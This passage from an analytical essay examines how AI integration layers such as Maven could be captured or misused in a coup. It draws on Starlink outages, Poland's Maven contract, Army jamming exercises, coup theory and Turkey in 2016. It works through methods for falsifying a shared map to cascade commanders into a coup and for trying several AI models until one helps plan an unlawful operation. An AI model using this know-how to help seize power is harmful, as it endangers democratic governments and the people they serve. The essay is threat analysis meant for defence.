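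The Pentagon could also secure control of the layer by contract. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that for mission-critical AI the government must be able to stop the system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and continue without the vendor. These powers would protect it against a supplier that sabotaged an update or withdrew. A frozen version would not stay useful for long, though, because it would receive no security fixes and would lack connections to new weapons and sensors. Like state-owned routing, these powers would also let a head of government keep using the system after a supplier had withdrawn in protest.

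### Starlink near Kherson

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops advancing in the Kherson region lost their internet connection, for which they relied on Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage there. At least a hundred terminals lost coverage. Drones stopped sending pictures, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. A few months before the report, Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify what was wrong.

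Starlink carries messages but does not combine data or assign tasks, so it is not an integration layer. Even so, if Reuters is right, a supplier with no military authority halted part of an offensive within hours. Musk could not have used his control of the service to send those troops somewhere else. Ukraine retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November, so the outage only delayed the advance.

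The Ukrainians at least knew that their connection had failed. A supplier that controlled their map could have left it running and changed the Russian positions it showed. The episode is also relevant to Maven, because SpaceX now owns xAI. It is one of the companies that CSIS lists as having agreed to provide AI on classified networks. An army that used both Starlink and Grok could lose a communications link and an AI model in a dispute with one company.

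### Poland's terms

Poland signed a contract for Maven on 27 November 2026. Its defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, put the price at about $300 million over five years and said the system would cover every command and branch of the armed forces, for both classified and unclassified work. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that the keys, servers and information would be "in the exclusive possession of the Polish military".

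If the contract matches this description, Palantir should be unable to read Polish data or switch the system off from abroad. A Polish administrator could still do both. The minister did not say who may inspect the source code, whether Poland can refuse updates, or what happens if Palantir stops sending them. Even without the keys or the servers, a supplier can write a fault or a changed threshold into an update that the customer then installs. The US government might also press Palantir, as an American company, to withdraw its support.

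Poland's cyber forces will continue to develop two AI systems of their own, Airon and Nefryt, which could give the country some independence, but it is unlikely to have a ready substitute for Maven. Kosiniak-Kamysz said that nothing else on the world market offers the same capabilities. He was defending his purchase, but if he believes this, he would be in a weak position in any dispute with Palantir.

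### Several models under one layer

Having ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini available protects the Pentagon if one supplier withdraws or falls behind, but the models may not check one another. Michael said that each has different attributes "depending on the mission", which suggests that the Pentagon chooses one model for each job rather than putting the same question to all of them.

Suppose each of three models would refuse to help plan an unlawful operation with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that the plotter gets help then depends on how the layer uses them:

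- **The layer consults one model:** 20 per cent.
- **The layer tries each model until one agrees:** 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.
- **All three models must agree:** 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

Buying more models therefore makes misuse easier if the person who controls the layer can try each one until one complies. Real models are also not fully independent, because their makers train them on much of the same material and the Pentagon wants all of them to accept any lawful use.

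Models can also catch mistakes, but only if the layer gives them the evidence. At Minab, recent imagery of the fence would have contradicted the old record. If three models each independently had a 70 per cent chance of noticing the fence in that imagery, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. If the layer gave them only the old record, they would presumably all repeat the error, and an officer might take their agreement as confirmation.

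The models could serve as checks on one another only if the layer sent the same question to each of them and at least one had data that had not come through the layer. Someone who does not control the routing would also have to see when the models' answers differ. State ownership of the routing would not by itself meet these conditions, since a Pentagon official could look for a compliant model just as easily as Palantir could.

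## Whether forces can refuse orders or act without the layer

If a plotter captures the layer or an outage disables it, the state depends on the officers and units the layer served. They can still refuse orders that come through it, check with one another through other channels, and fight with whatever they have left. If enough of them do, dividing the force still protects the state.

A captured layer is harder to cope with than a lost one, because officers who see nothing wrong on their screens have little reason to try another channel.

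### Twenty people in place of 2,000

If about 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000, far fewer people are now in a position to refuse orders. The comparison comes only from Probasco, whose team watched one development exercise and interviewed unnamed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. Her paper does not explain how the two cells' performance was measured or cite a source for either headcount. CSIS called the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but CSIS was quoting Probasco and did not confirm the comparison independently.

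The comparison is also between a war and an exercise, since the 2003 cell hunted real targets while the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon fired at practice ones. Some of the 2,000 presumably did work that other headquarters, or the companies that maintain Maven, now do without being counted. GAO reports only one figure from real operations. The same corps's targeting team handled 55 targets a day in support of a contingency operation, and officials believed AI could eventually raise this to 5,000. GAO does not give the team's size. A large saving in staff seems likely, but a hundredfold saving is much less certain.

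Even a tenfold reduction in staff would matter. Suppose 1 per cent of a staff of 2,000, or 20 people, would support a coup. In 2003, they could not have run the cell alone, because the other 1,980 people did nearly all the work. If 20 people are now enough, they can. If the true reduction is tenfold, the cell needs 200 people, and a plotter has to win over 10 per cent of the old staff instead of all of it.

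He would still have to find his supporters, and they would need the right access. Skill may be less of an obstacle, since the Army is developing an eight-hour course for Maven operators, according to Stenson.

A small cell is also easier to disrupt. One person who walks out of a cell of 20 removes 5 per cent of its capacity, compared with 0.05 per cent in a cell of 2,000, although the commander has only one person to replace.

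Speed makes refusal harder too. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people shared them, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer working at that pace might miss that somebody had changed the coordinates of an ordinary target, though he would still notice an order to shell the parliament.

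The comparison covers only the people who choose targets. Maven has not replaced gun crews, pilots or the soldiers who would have to stand outside a ministry, and a coup depends more on them than on the targeting staff.

### How much the layer has joined so far

A plotter who captured Maven today would not reach the whole American military, because much of it still runs on separate systems. In its April 2025 audit, GAO listed large data-sharing projects at eight of the eleven combatant commands, and the commands were pursuing them largely separately. Several commands could not explain how their projects fitted into CJADC2. Intelligence agencies often did not share their data with the rest of the Pentagon. The original goal was to connect every sensor to every weapon, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now considered this unrealistic and unhelpful. Officials in the Pentagon's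 AI office said there would be no single integration layer across the department.

Those findings are now 20 months old, and Maven has about five times as many users as it had then. GAO had also found one case in which separate functions, planning and logistics, were already connected. Planners at Central Command used to collect information from logistics staff separately and combine it in slides. After the AI office connected two large data systems, planners could see immediately whether supplies would support a plan. Some other commands had adopted the same tool.

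The Pentagon has disclosed little about its progress since. When DefenseScoop asked in August 2026 about the state of integration and whether every combatant command could use the latest technology through Maven, an official did not answer directly. DefenseScoop's sources said the department had revealed very little evidence that it was moving beyond fragmented deployments. The silence could mean that the work is going slowly or that it is going well on secret networks.

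The location of the gaps matters more than their number. GAO gives the example of Australia and Japan, which cannot share an American data network if they have no agreement to share data with each other. That gap could hurt all three countries in a Pacific war, but it would not help stop a coup in Washington. A gap between the layer and the troops stationed around the capital would help much more.

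### Retiring the older systems

The military is closing some of these gaps by replacing the systems on either side of them. NGC2 is meant to replace 13 command systems, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Poised for 30-Month NGC2 Sprint*. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that the systems it replaces each focused on a single function, such as fires, logistics or airspace. Together they in effect separated the functions, although nobody designed them as a safeguard against coups. NGC2 gives all the functions the same data.

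One of the systems being phased out is AFATDS, the artillery software through which Maven was sending fire missions in 2023. In September 2025, the 4th Infantry Division invited a Vietnam veteran to fire a howitzer at Fort Carson to mark the end of more than 30 years of AFATDS. Rogers (2025), in *From Vietnam to the future*, reports that the division was moving all its fires to a successor, the Artillery Execution Suite. But a photograph in Breaking Defense's *Army wants to field all 11 divisions NGC2 capabilities in five-year window* shows a staff sergeant still typing firing data into AFATDS at Fort Carson in February 2026.

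Elsewhere the change has been quick. The Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) describes an Army support group in Puerto Rico that received five days of help moving from the Command Post Computing Environment to Maven. The group's next exercise began two days later.

The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no schedule showing which units would receive it each year. Until the rollout is complete, a plotter who captured NGC2 would not reach much of the Army, though this protection shrinks with every division equipped.

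An old system is also useful only while people know how to use it. The Army's staff college plans to make Maven part of its core curriculum, so that graduates can use the system they will find in their units. An officer who has learned only Maven will struggle to use AFATDS, even if the unit still has it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September 2026 that doing things as the military always had was "the most risky course of action", according to Defense One. He was talking about war and bureaucracy, and he may well be right about those.

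### A division under electronic attack

During Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado in April and May 2026, the Army attacked its own 4th Infantry Division with 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). It wanted to see how the division would cope when NGC2 stopped working properly. The cyber teams looked for gaps in the network and tried to get past wi-fi passwords. Many of the soldiers had never faced electronic attack.

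When a link failed, units first had to work out whether the cause was a broken cable, a hardware fault or an attack, according to *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026). They then moved down a prepared list from their primary system to an alternate, a contingency and finally an emergency one. In a typical exercise, two or three reports of overcoming interference go up the chain of command, but at Ivy Mass there were hundreds. Soldiers evidently found many ways round the failures, but they also faced far more failures than usual, and Feeney does not count the times they found no way round.

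The opposing force had the most success when it jammed the division only partly. Soldiers whose connection became unreliable assumed that something was faulty and spent their time troubleshooting, whereas those who knew they were under attack switched on equipment that could detect the jamming. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, told Breaking Defense that partial jamming helped him more than shutting the network down, because a brigade finds workarounds if an outage lasts long enough.

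A plotter who controlled a layer could use the same tactic. Commanders of loyal units would suspect him and switch to their radios if he cut them all off at once, but they might blame the software for hours if he delayed only a few messages. The Army is developing algorithms within NGC2 to warn users of jamming. These should help against a foreign enemy, but someone who controlled NGC2 could presumably turn the warnings off.

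Units can keep using some of their software when they lose the wider network. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes vehicles that serve as hubs, with onboard computers that run applications. The division commander's armoured vehicle was the main hub, and other vehicles connected to it. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has also asked for $60 million for a browser-based command centre that would supplement Maven for users with poor connections.

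Both measures are meant for a layer that has gone down, and they offer less protection against one that somebody has tampered with. If a supplier had hidden a false threshold in an update before the connection failed, every hub would keep applying it.

The division also spread out more than usual, because NGC2 let its commanders work from almost anywhere. Brasher advised that if units felt uneasy about how far apart they were, the distance was probably about right. Scattered headquarters would be hard for a plotter to capture. But their commanders could not easily drive to a neighbour to ask what was happening, so they would depend even more on having a way to talk outside the layer.

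At Project Convergence in July, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, according to Axios. Others kept backup maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets, not out of distrust. Even so, an administrator could not edit those maps remotely.

The attackers in these exercises played outsiders trying to block the network or break into it. To test whether soldiers would refuse false orders, the Army would have to leave the network running, send a few units a plausible order from a genuine account, and count how many officers checked before obeying.

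### Two and a half hours without Starlink

Ukraine lost much of its military communications on the night of 24 July 2025, when an internal software failure took Starlink down around the world. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down along the entire front, and service returned at about 1:05 a.m. The outage was an accident, unlike the reported cut near Kherson in 2022.

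Ukrainian units carried on during the Starlink outage, but with much less information. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes Brovdi as writing that crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander said his unit had to postpone several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose system collects video from thousands of drone crews, said that without an internet connection the ability to fight was "practically gone". He wanted local networks that work without the internet.

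Dmitriev overstated the effect, since Brovdi's crews kept flying missions. Dmitriev also builds communications software, although his own system depends on the connections he was criticising. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the loss mainly affected coordination. A crew that already had a drone and a target could still attack, but a headquarters could not see what its crews saw or redeploy them.

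That might be enough to defend a government. Soldiers guarding a parliament know whom they are protecting without live video. Units further away would have a harder time. They would need to learn that a coup was under way and decide whose side to take, and two and a half hours is a long time to be out of touch.

### Coups as a problem of coordination

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers in a coup care more about ending up on the winning side than about who wins, and that they want to avoid fighting other soldiers. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the rest will do, and plotters win by convincing everybody that they have already won. This is why plotters try to seize the radio or television station, even when it has no military value. Coups are often settled within hours, with little fighting.

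Singh studied coups in Ghana by interviewing participants, and tested his ideas on a worldwide dataset. He found that coups by the most senior officers succeed much more often than those by junior ones. Generals can call meetings, send messages through the normal chain of command and make their success look inevitable, while a lieutenant has to take a radio station to get the same effect. In April 1967, a Ghanaian lieutenant with about 120 soldiers captured the radio station in Accra and came close to overthrowing the government. De Bruin puts more weight on whether soldiers have reasons to resist, but even soldiers with good reasons may stay in barracks if they think the coup has already succeeded.

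A layer could give an administrator the general's advantage. A simple model, of the kind that the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 to explain riots, shows how little time he might need. Suppose there are ten brigade commanders, and each joins a coup once he believes that enough of the others have joined:

- The first joins whatever the others do.
- The second and third each join if they believe two others have.
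- The fourth needs three others, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine.

If everybody knows the truth, the first commander joins and nobody follows, because one brigade is too few to persuade anyone else. But if a plotter controls the map for an hour and makes it show two brigades on his side, the second and third commanders join as well. Three brigades have then really joined, which is enough to persuade the fourth commander. The fourth persuades the fifth, and so on until all ten have joined.

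The map only has to be false until the second and third commanders have acted. If loyal officers then retake the layer and correct the map, it will accurately show three brigades in revolt, and the rest will still join them.

A telephone call could stop this, but one may not be enough. Suppose the second commander calls the brigade that has supposedly joined, learns that it hasn't, and stays out. If the third commander joins without calling anyone, two brigades really are in revolt, which is what the second commander was waiting for. To stop the coup, the second commander has to warn the third as well.

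Real commanders are less mechanical than this. Some would resist no matter how many brigades had joined, and if one brigade were known to be fighting back, the others might wait for more brigades to join before doing so themselves.

### Iraq's limits on communication

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how authoritarian governments managed their forces and how well those forces fought. Before the Iran-Iraq War began in 1980 and during its early years, Saddam Hussein restricted communication between neighbouring units, required decisions to go through Baghdad, limited realistic training and promoted officers for loyalty. These measures made it hard for commanders to plot together, but they also made it hard for tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft to support one another, and Iraq fought badly despite its good equipment.

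After Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam relaxed the restrictions for part of his forces, especially the Republican Guard. Those units trained together, and their commanders had more freedom to coordinate. In April 1988 they retook the peninsula in less than two days. Iraq also used chemical weapons and by then had more tanks than Iran, so better communication does not explain the whole victory. But Talmadge finds that Iraqi units fought better where Saddam had loosened his controls than where he had not.

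Saddam could not let his army coordinate well against Iran without also making it easier for the army to coordinate against him. A modern layer might remove much of that tradeoff. Units can share data in real time, as they must to fight well, while the ruler's staff reads everything they send. If two commanders begin to exchange suspicious messages, an administrator can close the link between them and leave the rest of the army connected.

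This works only if the layer carries nearly all the communication between units. Officers who can meet, telephone or use a messaging app can plot outside the layer, and they can use the same channels to check an order that looks wrong.

### Turkey in 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, a faction of the Turkish military seized the General Staff headquarters in Ankara and took the chief of staff hostage. From the headquarters, the plotters sent a martial-law order to officers across the country through the armed forces' own message system. They also forced a state television presenter to read out a statement.

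The plotters' opponents defeated them through other channels. Shortly after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan video-called a private news station, and as the presenter held her phone up to the camera, he told people to go out into the streets. Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, said on television that only a small group was involved. The head of the special forces, Zekai Aksakallı, phoned Sergeant Ömer Halisdemir and ordered him to shoot a general on his way to take over their headquarters. Halisdemir killed the general, whose men then killed Halisdemir. By the next day the coup had failed, and about 250 people, not counting the plotters, had died.

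Rival channels only partly explain why the coup against Erdoğan failed. The plotters began several hours early because they feared that the intelligence service had found them out, and they failed to capture Erdoğan. The General Staff later counted about 8,650 soldiers who took part, or 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. Armed police fought them, and crowds blocked their tanks. The plotters also had their own channel, a WhatsApp group where officers reported their progress.

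Still, Turkey shows that plotters can capture an official network without gaining control of the whole force. The martial-law order looked genuine, but anyone watching television soon had reason to doubt it. Aksakallı could telephone his sergeant, Halisdemir, without going through the General Staff. A sergeant who received the same call today might doubt that the caller was his commander, since AI can imitate a voice convincingly. A telephone call is a good check on a captured layer only if the two people can verify each other's identity, for example with a password agreed in person.

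### What a few hours of control would give each side

A layer helps whoever holds it, and in the first hours of a coup that could be either side:

| Use of the layer | What a plotter could do | What loyal officers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Find loyal units and see which are moving | Find the plotters' units, if these stay connected |
| Shape | Show brigades joining him that have not | Show everyone that most brigades are loyal |
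| Task | Send loyal units away from the capital | Send nearby units to protect the government |
| Deny service | Lock out commanders who refuse | Lock out the plotters' accounts |

Shaping probably helps a plotter the most, because its effects can last after he loses control of the layer. Commanders who have openly joined a coup cannot easily back out, and they have good reason to make sure it succeeds. A plotter who only locks people out gains less, because their access returns when he loses the layer, though by then he may have the president in custody.

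During a coup, loyal officers gain most from being able to tell everyone the truth at once. In the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the government had to do this through a journalist's telephone. With a layer like Maven, a single verified message to its users would reach every American combatant command in minutes. A government therefore has some reason to want such a layer, provided it can keep control of it.

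An officer outside the capital who wants to overthrow the government normally starts without control of the layer, so it works against him until he captures it. A supplier may be able to change what officers see but has no troops to exploit the confusion, so its help would be very valuable to someone who has them.

A head of government who misuses his office is in a stronger position than either, because he may control the layer from the beginning. His orders are also genuine, so an officer who telephones headquarters to check will have them confirmed. Independent channels still help against him, because officers can use them to find out who else intends to refuse. An officer who would join 20 others in disobeying may not want to be the only one. If the layer shows him that every other unit has acknowledged the order, he may obey, and so may 20 others looking at the same screen.

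Crewless weapons would have none of these ways out unless their designers gave them an independent way to check orders.
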